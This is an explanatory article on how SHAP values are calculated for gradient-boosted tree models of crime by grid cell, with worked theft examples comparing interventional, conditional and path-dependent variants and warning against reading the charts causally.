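# SHAP explanations of tree-based crime predictions: what they show and what they do not

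## What do these crime models predict, and what does a SHAP chart show?

SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, is a method for dividing one prediction of a machine-learning model among its inputs. Crime researchers often use it with gradient-boosted decision trees. These models predict well from tables of data, but nobody can read them directly. The result is usually a chart that lists inputs, such as past burglaries, pubs or rainfall, with a bar or a row of dots beside each. The marks show how far each input moved the model's predictions. They do not show how much each input adds to crime, although many readers will take them that way.

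### Crime by cell and period

The term "predictive policing" spread in the late 2000s, when William Bratton, then chief of the Los Angeles police, worked with US federal officials on forecasting crime from data. Two types of methods came out of that period, according to *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026), an overview from the R Street Institute, a US think tank. Person-based methods make predictions about individuals. For example, the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner (2023) published a model that uses up to 20 crimes from the record of someone linked to stalking to estimate how much harm that person will do in the next year. Place-based methods estimate how much crime the police will record in each area over a coming period.

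The first step is to divide the map into cells. *From Data to Action* (Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana, 2026) divided Newark, New Jersey, into 555 squares with sides of 1,000 feet (about 300 metres) and used monthly data from 2020 to 2023. Each row of the table represents one cell in one month, and a yes-or-no outcome column shows whether the police recorded any robbery there that month. The paper did the same for burglary, theft, vehicle theft, and serious assault together with homicide. The outcome includes only recorded crime, which is crime that people reported to the police or that officers discovered and entered in their data.

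The remaining columns hold the features, the inputs from which the model predicts. Lagged crime, which is crime recorded earlier in the same cell or nearby, strongly influences the predictions of most such models. The Newark table has the cell's own crime over the previous six months, several running averages, and weighted sums of recent crime in the surrounding cells. It also has census figures on income, employment, age and housing; the presence of various kinds of businesses and public places; and the weather. The weather readings all come from one station at the airport, so they are identical for every cell in a given month and can help the model distinguish between months but not between cells. Census figures differ between cells but stay fixed for a whole year.

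Developers choose very different grids. For Lincoln, Nebraska, the makers of HunchLab, a US patrol-planning product, used 500-foot cells and single hours. Upturn, a US non-profit, counted about 12,000 cells and 26,000 hours in three years of data, or 312 million rows. In 2021, South Korea's police announced a nationwide system that grades the risk in 100-metre squares for two-hour slots, Lee reported in *Police to Expand Nationwide Operation of AI-Based 'Crime Risk Prediction and Analysis'*. West Midlands Police's *Predicting Violent Crime* (2020) describes a much coarser grid of 898 rectangles, each a little over one square kilometre, and periods of four weeks, the cycle on which the force assigns its officers. A finer grid leaves more rows with no recorded crime. Even with Newark's fairly large cells and whole months, the police recorded a robbery in only about 4% of the rows and a vehicle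 theft in 23%.

### How boosted trees arrive at a number

A decision tree is a series of splits that ends in a number. For example, an invented tree that predicts the number of robberies in a cell next month first separates cells with two or more robberies in the past six months from the rest. It then splits the cells with that history by whether they have a bar, predicting 1.2 robberies for those that do and 0.6 for those that don't. It splits the quieter cells by population, predicting 0.3 robberies where more than 1,000 people live and 0.1 elsewhere. Anyone can trace how this tree reaches a prediction, but even here there is no single answer to how much a bar matters, because it makes no difference to the prediction for a quiet cell.

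One small tree predicts poorly, so gradient boosting adds more trees one at a time, fitting each to the errors that remain. Suppose the first tree predicts 1.2 robberies for a cell with a robbery history and a bar, but the cell had two, so the prediction was 0.8 too low. The second tree predicts these errors instead of robberies, and it may split on a different variable, such as robberies in neighbouring cells. If it predicts an error of 0.5 for this cell, the model adds only a fraction of that, perhaps a tenth, and the prediction rises from 1.2 to 1.25. These small steps help keep the model from fitting flukes in the data. A third tree then predicts the errors that are still left, and so on. XGBoost, which Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana used, is a common and fast implementation of gradient boosting.

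Their XGBoost model has 500 trees. If each had just three splits, arranged as in the example, one prediction would take 1,000 comparisons and add up 500 numbers. The same feature can appear in hundreds of trees, with different cut-offs and after different earlier splits, so it may raise the total in one tree and lower it in another. A single tree means little by itself because it corrects the ones before it. Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana rate their models on three tests of readability: whether the model has few enough parts, whether a person could reason through all of it, and whether its parts make sense separately. XGBoost is the only one of their eight models that fails all three.

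### The three usual charts

SHAP condenses that sum into one number per feature, called a SHAP value. For one cell in one month, it uses a rule from game theory to divide the difference between the model's prediction and a baseline among the features. The baseline is the model's average prediction over a set of background cases. SHAP values can be positive or negative, and adding them all to the baseline gives exactly the model's prediction.

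A waterfall or force plot shows how each feature moves the prediction for one case up or down from the baseline. Say the baseline is 0.4 robberies and the model predicts 1.5 for a certain cell. The plot might start at 0.4, rise by 0.7 for past robberies, 0.3 for a bar and 0.2 for crime in neighboring cells, then fall by 0.1 for cold weather, ending at 1.5. An analyst can use this plot to see why the model put a particular cell near the top of the list.

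A bar chart of mean absolute SHAP ranks features by their average effect on the model's predictions. For each feature, it averages the size of the SHAP values over many cells, ignoring their sign. If the signs were kept, a feature that raised half the predictions by 0.5 and lowered the other half by 0.5 would average zero and appear to have no effect. Without them, though, the chart doesn't show direction. A long bar for "median rent" may mean that high rents raise predictions, lower them, or raise them in some districts and lower them in others. The chart also hides large effects that occur in only a few cells. If a stadium adds two crimes to the prediction for the one cell in Newark that contains it and makes almost no difference to the other 554, its mean absolute SHAP is below 0.01, which puts it at the bottom of the chart.

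The dot plot, or beeswarm plot, has a row for each feature and a dot in that row for each cell. The dot is on the right if the feature raised the prediction for that cell and on the left if it lowered it. Colour shows whether the feature's value was high or low. If the low-distance dots in the row for "distance to nearest bar" are on the right, then closeness to a bar raised predictions. The plot also shows whether a feature changed the predictions for every cell a little or for a few cells a lot.

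Two things are easy to miss in all of these charts. The horizontal axis is not always in crimes. When the outcome is a yes or a no, the trees usually add up to log-odds, a scale that a further formula turns into a probability, and many charts keep the log-odds. The other is that SHAP divides up a wrong prediction as neatly as a right one. Wrong ones are common in this field: in West Midlands Police's *Evaluation of the predictive tools for short term forecasting of Knife Crime* (2023), 36% of the model's positive predictions came true on average, and they caught 17% of the cases where a knife crime did occur. (The force still preferred the model to its old hotspot maps, which caught far more of the crimes but sent officers to many more places where nothing happened.)

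### Three questions that one chart seems to answer

A SHAP chart is designed only to explain why the model made a particular prediction. An official may also want to know which factors are associated with crime in the city or what would reduce it, but the chart was not made to answer those questions.

In *Mapping the Risk Terrain for Crime Using Machine Learning*, Wheeler and Steenbeek (2020) predicted robberies in Dallas with a random forest, a model that averages many separately grown trees. They illustrate in a footnote how a prediction of 5 crimes in one place might break down: 3.6 from the distance to the nearest liquor store, 1.3 from the share of residents in poverty, and 0.1 from everything else. A SHAP chart would count such parts from the baseline, not from zero. This breakdown does not show that closing the store would prevent three or four robberies. Wheeler and Steenbeek warn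 that the features they highlight correlate with crime and help to predict it, but that nobody should infer a causal mechanism from them.

Another model used only the map coordinates of each cell. Its predictions were not as good as the full model's, but they were still excellent. A SHAP chart for this model would attribute its predictions entirely to east–west and north–south position. The chart would correctly describe how the model reached its predictions, but it would not explain why people commit robberies in Dallas.

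Which features are associated with crime is a question about the data, not about one model. Wheeler and Steenbeek ask how much crime differs, on average, between two groups of cells that differ in one feature and match in all the others. SHAP values can suggest an answer, but a model that predicts well from one feature may make little use of another that carries the same information. The question of what would reduce crime concerns change within a cell, and a comparison between cells answers it only under strict assumptions.

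*Crime Prediction and Factor Analysis of Incheon Metropolitan City*, a South Korean study by Kim, Kim and Kim, applied SHAP to an XGBoost model and named police crackdowns on prostitution and reports of missing or runaway teenagers as major factors with a large influence on crime. This may well be right as a description of the model, whose predictions moved a good deal with those two counts. The counts are also plausibly high where recorded crime is high. But if the result answered the third question, about how to reduce crime, the advice to the city would be to carry out fewer crackdowns and discourage parents from reporting missing children. Both features are records of trouble that has already come to police attention. Lagged crime is the same kind of feature, and a city cannot change how many crimes were recorded last month.

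### Who makes these charts, and do police forces use them?

The published SHAP charts of crime come mainly from university researchers, who often write with city officials in mind. *Correlation analysis between urban environment features and crime*, for example, used 373,387 crime reports from Daegu, also in South Korea. The study compared several models, chose XGBoost, identified the key variables with SHAP, and used the resulting prediction map to judge where the city needs more security cameras. The camera recommendations were based on the map, but a planner who receives both could easily treat the SHAP chart as the reason for them.

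A search of public documents found no police force that uses SHAP in its operations, but this does not prove that none does. Avon and Somerset Police in south-west England alone have deployed 40 to 50 models since 2013. An analyst can draw a SHAP chart with a few lines of code, and people outside the force may never hear of it.

West Midlands Police are unusually open about their models, because an ethics committee examines them in public. In 2025 the force answered a freedom-of-information request by listing four machine-learning models in use, including one for knife crime and one for vehicle theft by grid cell. *Theft of Motor Vehicles* (West Midlands Police, 2023) describes the vehicle-theft model as a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate term for each input, rather than a boosted-tree model. Analysts can plot each term, so they have much less need of SHAP. In early 2023,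 the force gave only 13 people access to the knife-crime dashboard: three of its developers, plus the intelligence analysts and senior officers of one violence-reduction project. The analysts combined the forecasts with other intelligence to recommend where to send a taskforce of 26 officers, and a board under an assistant chief constable decided.

West Midlands Police has shown outsiders something close to a SHAP chart at least once, for a model about offenders. In 2019 its ethics committee received a note with plots of how the estimated probability changed as each of the five most important features increased (West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner, 2019). According to the minutes, the presenter accepted that people who were not data scientists might not find the results easy to interpret.

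In the United States, patrol officers may see a kind of explanation. HunchLab now belongs to SoundThinking, a policing-technology company, according to a presentation on the National Academies website. SoundThinking's *A Citizen's Guide to ResourceRouter* (2021) describes the company's current patrol software, which gives officers entering a patrol area a briefing on the most likely crimes and "risk terrain factors to be aware of". The guide doesn't name the algorithm or the method that selects those factors, so they could come from SHAP or a much simpler rule.

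The best evidence on how police react to explanations comes from Germany. SKALA, a unit of North Rhine-Westphalia's state criminal investigation office, sends out weekly burglary forecasts from a random forest, without any explanation method. In *Dialogue-based XAI for predictive policing* (2025), Beer, Mindlin and colleagues gave four police analysts a trial tool that answered questions about the forecasts. It measured feature importance with LIME, which fits a simple model to the complex model's outputs near one case, rather than with SHAP. Because the researchers had no access to SKALA's model, they explained a stand-in trained on its outputs. With four people and a substitute model, the trial is suggestive at most. The analysts liked having the information but struggled with features such as the concentration of offences within a given radius and time window. One of them described an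 explanation that would have made sense: a quarter is unimportant because its residents have little money, cannot afford watches and therefore do not get burgled. That analyst wanted to know why burglars choose one quarter over another, which a list of feature contributions from LIME or SHAP does not explain.

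## How is a SHAP value calculated for a boosted-tree model?

In a boosted-tree model, the amount a feature adds to a prediction usually depends on the other features, which makes it harder to divide the prediction among them. An invented model predicts monthly thefts in a cell from two yes-or-no features: whether the cell has a nightlife venue (B) and whether past theft there was high (P). It predicts 2 thefts for a cell with neither, 4 for a cell with only a venue, 6 for a cell with only high past theft, and 12 for a cell with both. On its own, the venue adds 2 thefts and high past theft adds 4, which would bring the total to 8. The other 4 thefts appear only when the two features occur together, and it isn't obvious which feature should get credit for them.

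In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee built SHAP on a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in the early 1950s for sharing a team's winnings among its players. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the prediction and the baseline.

### Revealing the features one at a time

Suppose an analyst wants to explain the prediction of 12 for a cell with both features. The rule starts with nothing known about the cell, reveals its features one by one, and credits each feature with the change in the prediction when it is revealed. This requires a value function, v(S), which defines the model's prediction when only the features in the set S are known. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, describes the choice of value function as often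 the most consequential one in the calculation.

Interventional SHAP, a common variant, fills in the unknown features from the background data, ignoring any correlation with the known ones. Despite its name, it does not estimate what an intervention in the city would do. Suppose the background is 100 cells, of which 40 have neither a venue nor high past theft, 10 have only a venue, 10 have only high past theft and 40 have both. With no features known, the baseline is the model's average prediction over the background, (40 × 2 + 10 × 4 + 10 × 6 + 40 × 12) / 100 = 6.6.

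We calculate v(B) by giving all 100 cells a venue and leaving their past theft unchanged. Half of them have high past theft, so the model predicts 12 for those and 4 for the rest, and the average is v(B) = 8. We calculate v(P) by giving all the cells high past theft and leaving their venues unchanged. Half have a venue, so the model predicts 12 for those and 6 for the rest, and the average is v(P) = 9. With both features known, the prediction is 12.

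If the venue comes first, it raises the prediction from 6.6 to 8, a contribution of 1.4. Past theft then raises it to 12, a contribution of 4. In the opposite order, past theft contributes 2.4 and the venue contributes 3. The order matters because the feature that comes second is credited with more of the joint effect. Shapley's rule averages the two orders, which gives the venue 2.2 and past theft 3.2. These add up to 5.4, the difference between 6.6 and 12.

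For any number of features, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

φᵢ is the SHAP value of feature i, and M is the number of features. The sum Σ runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of features in S. S ∪ {i} is S with i added, so the second bracket is the resulting change in the prediction. The exclamation mark means factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! is 1 by convention. The first bracket is the weight of S, which is the share of all possible feature orders in which the features in S, and no others, come before i. With two features, both sets get a weight of one half, as in the example. With three, the empty set gets 1/3, each single-feature set 1/6, and the pair 1/3.

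Comparing the busy cell with each background cell in turn gives the same numbers. Against a cell with neither feature, the difference in predictions is 10, and the rule assigns 4 to the venue and 6 to past theft. Against a cell with only a venue, past theft gets the whole difference of 8. Against a cell with only high past theft, the venue gets the whole difference of 6. Against another cell with both, there is no difference to divide. Averaged over the 100 cells, the venue gets 0.4 × 4 + 0.1 × 6 = 2.2, as before. An interventional SHAP value is therefore an average of many comparisons, and it depends on which background cells the analyst chose.

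### The properties that single out this formula

There are many other ways to divide up 5.4 thefts. The usual argument for Shapley's rule is that, once the value function is fixed, it is the only one with all four of the following properties.

Efficiency means that the SHAP values add up exactly to the prediction minus the baseline, so the whole difference is divided among the features in the model. If a street festival increased past theft but the model has no festival feature, no bar in the chart will represent the festival.

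Symmetry means that two features get equal values if they change the prediction equally whatever else is known. Suppose a model adds 6 thefts only for cells that have both a bar and a bus station, and that the two are equally common in the background data and occur independently. In a cell with both, the two features get equal values, even if one is nearer the top of a tree.

A null player is a feature that never changes v(S) when added to S, and its SHAP value is zero. Under interventional SHAP, any feature that no tree splits on is a null player, even if it is strongly correlated with crime in the city.

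Additivity means that when a model is the sum of other models, a feature's SHAP value for the whole model is the sum of its SHAP values for those models. Software can therefore calculate SHAP values for each tree in a 500-tree boosted model separately and add them up.

Lundberg and Lee argued from a slightly different list of properties, relying heavily on consistency. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are known, that feature's SHAP value must not fall. An earlier method for trees, by Ando Saabas, lacked this property. It follows the case down the tree and credits each change in the average prediction to the feature at that split, so it uses only one order of features, the order of the splits.

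Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, showed the problem with two small trees that score the risk of a disease. The first predicts 80 for a patient with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else. The second adds 10 for any patient with a cough, which makes cough matter more, and it splits on cough first. For a patient with both symptoms, Saabas's method lowers the credit for cough from 40 to 25, while SHAP raises it from 30 to 35. They also showed the first tree to 34 people recruited online and asked them to divide the credit between the symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split, which SHAP also gives.

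Lundberg and Lee left symmetry out of the uniqueness theorem in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* because they thought that consistency implied it. Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, a bachelor's thesis from the University of Amsterdam, gave a counterexample and then a full proof with symmetry restored. Without symmetry, rules other than Shapley's can meet the theorem's conditions. In the theft example, a rule that always reveals the venue before past theft would give the venue 1.4 and past theft 4. Its values add up, it gives nothing to features that change nothing, and it is consistent, yet it isn't Shapley's rule. The gap in the theorem doesn't affect the numbers that SHAP software produces.

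All of this concerns how to divide the total once v(S) is given. Other value functions give different SHAP values that have the same four properties. Critics also dispute whether these are the properties an explanation needs.

### How TreeSHAP avoids listing every subset

Two features give four sets, but 30 give 2³⁰, more than a billion, and each needs its own v(S). For most kinds of model, software can only approximate the answer by sampling some of the sets. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced TreeSHAP, an algorithm that calculates the exact answer for trees without going through the sets one by one.

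The direct calculation takes O(TL2ᴹ) time for one prediction, and TreeSHAP takes O(TLD²). T is the number of trees, L is the largest number of leaves (end points) in any tree, M is the number of features, and D is the largest number of splits between the top of a tree and a leaf. O notation describes how the running time grows, ignoring constant factors. With 500 trees, 64 leaves per tree, a depth of 6 and 30 features, the first expression is about 34 trillion and the second is about 1.2 million.

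The structure of the trees reduces the computation. Because of additivity, the algorithm can treat each leaf as a small model that outputs the leaf's number if a case passes every test on the way down and zero otherwise. As Mitchell, Frank and Holmes (2020) explain in *GPUTreeShap*, the SHAP values for a tree are the sum of those for its separate paths. A path with six splits tests at most six features, so the other 24 are null players for that leaf. Ignoring them already cuts the number of subsets from about a billion to 64.

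The algorithm keeps one running total for each subset size from zero to six instead of listing those 64 subsets, because a subset's weight in Shapley's formula depends only on its size. On the way down the tree, it updates the totals for each newly tested feature using two factors. If the feature is known, the factor is 1 when the case passes the test and 0 when it fails. If the feature is unknown, the factor is the share of training cases that took that branch. At the leaf, the algorithm takes each feature out of the totals in turn and compares the leaf's weight with that feature known and unknown. The difference, multiplied by the leaf's value, is the feature's contribution from that leaf. With up to D features on the path and about D steps for each, the work per leaf grows with D².

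This original version uses the training shares, so it computes path-dependent SHAP values, which may not match the interventional values in the theft example. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) added an interventional version. It sends the explained case down the tree together with one background case, following a single branch when both cases go the same way and both branches when they split. At each leaf, it needs only the number of features on which the cases have split and for how many of those it followed the explained case. Its running time is O(TRL), where R is the number of background cases, so using more of them slows the calculation. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues used 200 background cases, and the documentation of the SHAP software library recommends between 100 and 1,000.

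In the 2018 tests, TreeSHAP took 0.08 seconds to explain a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10, with 100 features. This speed is largely why researchers can draw a dot for every cell in a city. The calculation has since become faster. According to XGBoost's release notes for *3.3.0 (Jun 17, 2026)*, the developers replaced the TreeSHAP code with a newer method, which Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) describe in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*.

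The newer method treats each of the other features as known with some probability p. In the theft example, the venue's contribution is 1.4 if past theft is unknown and 3 if it is known, so its average is 1.4 × (1 − p) + 3 × p. Averaging that over all values of p from 0 to 1 gives the same 2.2 as before. For a tree, the expression is always a polynomial in p, and in practice eight well-chosen values of p are enough to average it as precisely as the computer's arithmetic allows. Across 12 test models, the method ran between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as the old code on an ordinary processor. Both compute the same path-dependent values, although the old code became unreliable for trees deeper than 32. Mitchell and colleagues note that high-performing boosted trees are almost never deeper than 16. The change of method should therefore rarely alter a SHAP chart of crime predictions.

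### Separating the joint effects

A SHAP value of 2.2 for the venue mixes what the venue does alone with its share of what it does together with past theft. SHAP interaction values pull these apart. For two features i and j, the formula is:

Φᵢⱼ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 2)! / (2 × (M − 1)!) ] × [ v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S) ]

The sum runs over the sets S that contain neither feature. The last bracket measures how much more feature i contributes when j is known than when it isn't. In the busy cell, the venue contributes 3 when past theft is known and 1.4 when it is unknown, a difference of 1.6. The 2 in the formula splits this difference equally, so each feature gets an interaction value of 0.8. The rest of each feature's SHAP value is its main effect, which is 1.4 for the venue and 2.4 for past theft. The two interaction values and two main effects again add up to 5.4.

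The 1.6 is smaller than the 4 thefts the model adds for the combination, again because of the background. Only the 40 cells with neither feature differ from the busy cell in both respects, and 40% of 4 is 1.6.

Interaction values are slower to compute, because the algorithm has to run twice for every feature, once with it known and once with it unknown, which multiplies the running time by M. But they can help explain why the same feature value has different SHAP values in different cases. In Lundberg and colleagues' model of mortality in the United States, the SHAP value of a systolic blood pressure of 180 varied between 0.2 and 0.6 on the model's logarithmic risk scale. High blood pressure raised predicted risk more for younger people, and this interaction with age accounted for most of the variation. A crime analyst could check in the same way whether the presence of a bar raises the prediction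 mainly in cells that already have a lot of recorded crime, which an ordinary bar chart would not show.

### When the units are log-odds

The theft model predicts a number of crimes, so its SHAP values are also in crimes. For XGBoost models with a yes-or-no outcome, the SHAP library gives SHAP values in log-odds by default. The odds are the probability of a crime divided by the probability of no crime, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

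Adding 1.1 to the log-odds roughly triples the odds. A risk of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, and tripling them gives 1 to 3, or 25%. The same +1.1 takes a risk of 25% to odds of 1 to 1, or 50%. The bar on the chart is the same length in both cases, although the risk rises by 15 percentage points in one cell and 25 in the other. In Newark, where the police recorded a robbery in about 4% of the rows, +1.1 would raise a cell at that average risk to only about 11%.

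The baseline is the average of the log-odds, which doesn't convert back into the average risk. If one cell has a risk of 1% and another 50%, their average risk is 25.5%, but their average log-odds correspond to a risk of about 9%.

Analysts can use the SHAP library to calculate values that add up to a probability instead. The library must calculate these from scratch because individual SHAP values have no simple conversion, and it currently supports this option only for interventional SHAP. Scikit-learn's random forests, another common choice, output probabilities directly. Two crime studies may therefore show similar-looking charts in different units, whose bar lengths can't be meaningfully compared.

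### Reading the sign and the average

Repeating the interventional calculation for the other kinds of cell in the theft example gives these values:

| Venue (B) | High past theft (P) | Cells in background | Predicted thefts | SHAP value of B | SHAP value of P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 40 | 2 | −1.8 | −2.8 |
| Yes | No | 10 | 4 | +1.2 | −3.8 |
| No | Yes | 10 | 6 | −2.8 | +2.2 |
| Yes | Yes | 40 | 12 | +2.2 | +3.2 |

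In a waterfall plot for the quietest cell, "nightlife venue" would have a bar of −1.8, even though nightlife venues always raise this model's predictions. The bar is negative because this cell has no venue and many background cells do. A hurried reader could misread it as showing that venues reduce theft in this model. The sign of a SHAP value is relative to the baseline, so it does not show whether more of the feature would raise or lower the prediction.

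A positive sign can mislead in the same way. Suppose a model uses only the number of bars and predicts 2 thefts for cells with none, 9 for cells with a few and 7 for cells with many. If each kind of cell makes up a third of the background, the baseline is 6. A cell with many bars then gets +1, but going from a few bars to many lowers the prediction by 2. To see how the prediction changes with the feature, a reader needs a plot of many cells' SHAP values against the feature's values.

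Mean absolute SHAP over the 100 cells is 2 for the venue and 3 for past theft. These averages don't show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction, so the venue's bar would be the same length if the analyst had recorded the feature as "no nightlife venue". The signed values average to zero for both features, as they always do in interventional SHAP when the explained cells are also the background.

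Mean absolute SHAP also does not measure accuracy, because its calculation does not use the number of thefts the police recorded. A feature with a high mean absolute SHAP value may even make the predictions worse.

To study a model's accuracy, analysts can apply the same formula to its loss, a measure of its error on each case, instead of to its prediction. Lundberg and colleagues tried this on a model that predicts how long hospital procedures take. They deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data. The fault did not show in the model's overall error, but the part of the error credited to one of the rooms jumped at the point of the swap. The SHAP library can also do this for yes-or-no models, but the analyst has to supply the recorded outcomes and a background dataset, and the resulting chart differs from the usual one.

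## Why can SHAP variants explain the same prediction differently?

In the last example, interventional SHAP attributed 2.2 thefts to the nightlife venue. With the same model, cell and 100 background cells, conditional SHAP attributes 2.5. Path-dependent SHAP attributes either 1.3 or 3.4. All three variants apply Shapley's rule in the same way and differ only in the value function v(S), the rule for handling unknown features.

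### Three ways to fill in an unknown feature

For the busy cell, which has a venue (B) and high past theft (P), all the variants start from the baseline of 6.6 and end at the prediction of 12. They can therefore disagree only because of differences in v(B) and v(P), the predictions when only one feature is known.

Interventional SHAP gave v(B) = 8 and v(P) = 9. Conditional SHAP takes into account that venues and high past theft tend to occur together in the background data. For v(B), it averages the predictions for only the 50 cells that have a venue, which gives (40 × 12 + 10 × 4) / 50 = 10.4. For v(P), it averages over the 50 cells with high past theft, which gives (40 × 12 + 10 × 6) / 50 = 10.8.

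Path-dependent SHAP follows the busy cell's branch when a split uses a known feature. If the feature is unknown, it follows both branches and weights them by their shares of the training cases. Suppose the model is a single tree, trained on the same 100 cells, that splits first on past theft and then on venues. For v(B), past theft is unknown, so the algorithm gives each side of the first split half the weight. It then follows the venue branch on both sides and averages the predictions, 12 and 4, to get 8. For v(P), it follows the high-theft branch, where 40 of the 50 training cells have a venue, so the result is 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 6 = 10.8.

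A second tree splits on venues first and past theft second. It has the same four leaves, so every cell gets the same prediction as before. But v(B) is now 10.4 and v(P) is 9.

| Variant | v(B) | v(P) | SHAP value of B | SHAP value of P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 8 | 9 | (1.4 + 3) / 2 = 2.2 | (2.4 + 4) / 2 = 3.2 |
| Conditional | 10.4 | 10.8 | (3.8 + 1.2) / 2 = 2.5 | (4.2 + 1.6) / 2 = 2.9 |
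| Path-dependent, P split first | 8 | 10.8 | (1.4 + 1.2) / 2 = 1.3 | (4.2 + 4) / 2 = 4.1 |
| Path-dependent, B split first | 10.4 | 9 | (3.8 + 3) / 2 = 3.4 | (2.4 + 1.6) / 2 = 2.0 |

The two numbers in each bracket are the feature's contributions when it comes first and when it comes second. The path-dependent rows mix the other two variants, using the conditional v for the feature at the top of the tree and the interventional v for the lower one. The top feature gets its conditional v because the algorithm weights the later split by the cases in the branch it has already entered. Past theft therefore gets three times as much credit as the venue in one tree and much less than the venue in the other.

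### The order of the splits can change the ranking

*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) presents two trees that compute exactly the same function and fit the data about equally well. For a non-negligible part of the data, path-dependent SHAP ranked a different feature first in each tree, while interventional SHAP gave the same values for both.

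Filom and colleagues show that the path-dependent calculation, which Lundberg and colleagues introduced as a way to estimate the conditional value function, estimates neither that function nor the interventional one, even with very large datasets. The theft example shows why more data doesn't help, since 100,000 cells in the same proportions would leave every number in the table unchanged. Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024) proved in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* that the gap between path-dependent and interventional values can persist with unlimited data.

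The usual training algorithm would split on past theft first because that separates the cells slightly better. The average prediction is 10.8 with high past theft and 2.4 without, while splitting on venues gives averages of 10.4 and 2.8. Somewhat different training cells could reverse that choice. In a boosted model, some trees will split on one feature first and some on the other, so the distortions may partly cancel out.

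It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Liu and colleagues found substantial differences in simulations. Campbell, Roder and colleagues (2021), in *Exact Shapley Values for Local and Model-True Explanations of Decision Tree Ensembles*, found the path-dependent and interventional values nearly identical on simulated and medical data, at least compared with their own alternative. Crime tables often contain several overlapping measures of past crime, so an analyst shouldn't assume that the two will agree, and can easily check by calculating both.

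Campbell and colleagues criticized both variants for a different reason. If a tree splits on robbery history first, then on bars for busy cells and population for quiet ones, a busy cell's prediction never depends on its population, yet both variants can give population some credit. This is reasonable for explaining how the prediction differs from the average, since population affects the predictions for the quiet cells in that average, but odd for describing the path the cell took. Their alternative, Eject, stops at the first split on an unknown feature and returns the average for the cases that reached that point. It gives no credit to features off the path, but Filom and colleagues show that it too can give different answers for trees that make identical predictions.

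### Credit for a feature the model never uses

Suppose a second theft model ignores venues and predicts 12 thefts where past theft is high and 2 elsewhere. The baseline over the same 100 cells is 7, so the SHAP values for the busy cell must add up to 5.

Interventional SHAP gives all 5 to past theft, because adding a venue to a cell never changes this model's prediction. Path-dependent SHAP does the same, because the tree has no split on venues. Conditional SHAP gives the venue some of the credit, because cells with a venue are more likely to have high past theft. The average prediction for the 50 cells with a venue is (40 × 12 + 10 × 2) / 50 = 10, which is 3 above the baseline. The venue therefore contributes 3 if it is added before past theft, but 0 if it is added after, because past theft alone determines the prediction. Its SHAP value is the average of the two, 1.5, and past theft gets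 the remaining 3.5.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a simple example in which a feature the model does not use always equals the one it does use. Conditional SHAP splits the credit equally between them. This is consistent with Shapley's null-player rule, because the rule applies to v(S) rather than to the model, and under the conditional definition v(S) changes when the unused feature becomes known. Sundararajan and Najmi therefore proposed Dummy, a stricter rule that conditional SHAP breaks. It gives zero credit to any feature that can never change the model's output.

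Researchers disagree about whether a feature should get credit when the model doesn't use it directly. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes both sides of this "indirect influence" debate. Adler and colleagues want a feature to get credit for the information it carries, even if the model gets that information through another feature. Merrick and Taly call it paradoxical to credit a feature that cannot affect the output.

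Conditional SHAP can credit a feature that the model doesn't use, which might help a crime analyst look for bias. If a model leaves out the ethnic make-up of each cell, interventional SHAP must give that feature a value of zero, but conditional SHAP can give it a large value if the model's other features carry the same information. Chen, Janizek and colleagues suggest this use in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), though they note that an ordinary correlation analysis can also find features that act as proxies for the missing one.

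They also show that conditional SHAP has a drawback, since it can credit a feature the model doesn't use. They trained a mortality model on age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. When they added body mass index to the features to explain, conditional SHAP gave it credit and reduced the credit of the others. Two analysts could therefore draw different charts of the same model just because one listed an extra feature.

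### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the purpose. Interventional SHAP is "true to the model", because it credits only what the model uses. Conditional SHAP is "true to the data", because it spreads credit over features that carry the same information. (The labels are easy to confuse, and Campbell and colleagues swap them when they summarise this argument.)

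They tested each variant on a task that suited it. For the first, they trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, and replaced up to ten of them, one at a time, with the average applicant's value. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This is close to true by definition. Their model is linear in log-odds, and for a linear model the interventional SHAP value is

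φᵢ = βᵢ × (xᵢ − μᵢ)

where βᵢ is the feature's coefficient, xᵢ is its value for this case and μᵢ is its background average. That is exactly how much the log-odds change when the feature is set to its average. The test confirms that interventional SHAP describes the model's response to new inputs, but says nothing about what would happen to the applicants.

The second test used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The model was a lasso, which tends to choose one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40, because it also gave credit to genes that the model had dropped. But the data included every systematic cause of the simulated response. A crime dataset leaves out many influences on crime, so this result is weak support for using conditional SHAP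 to look for causes.

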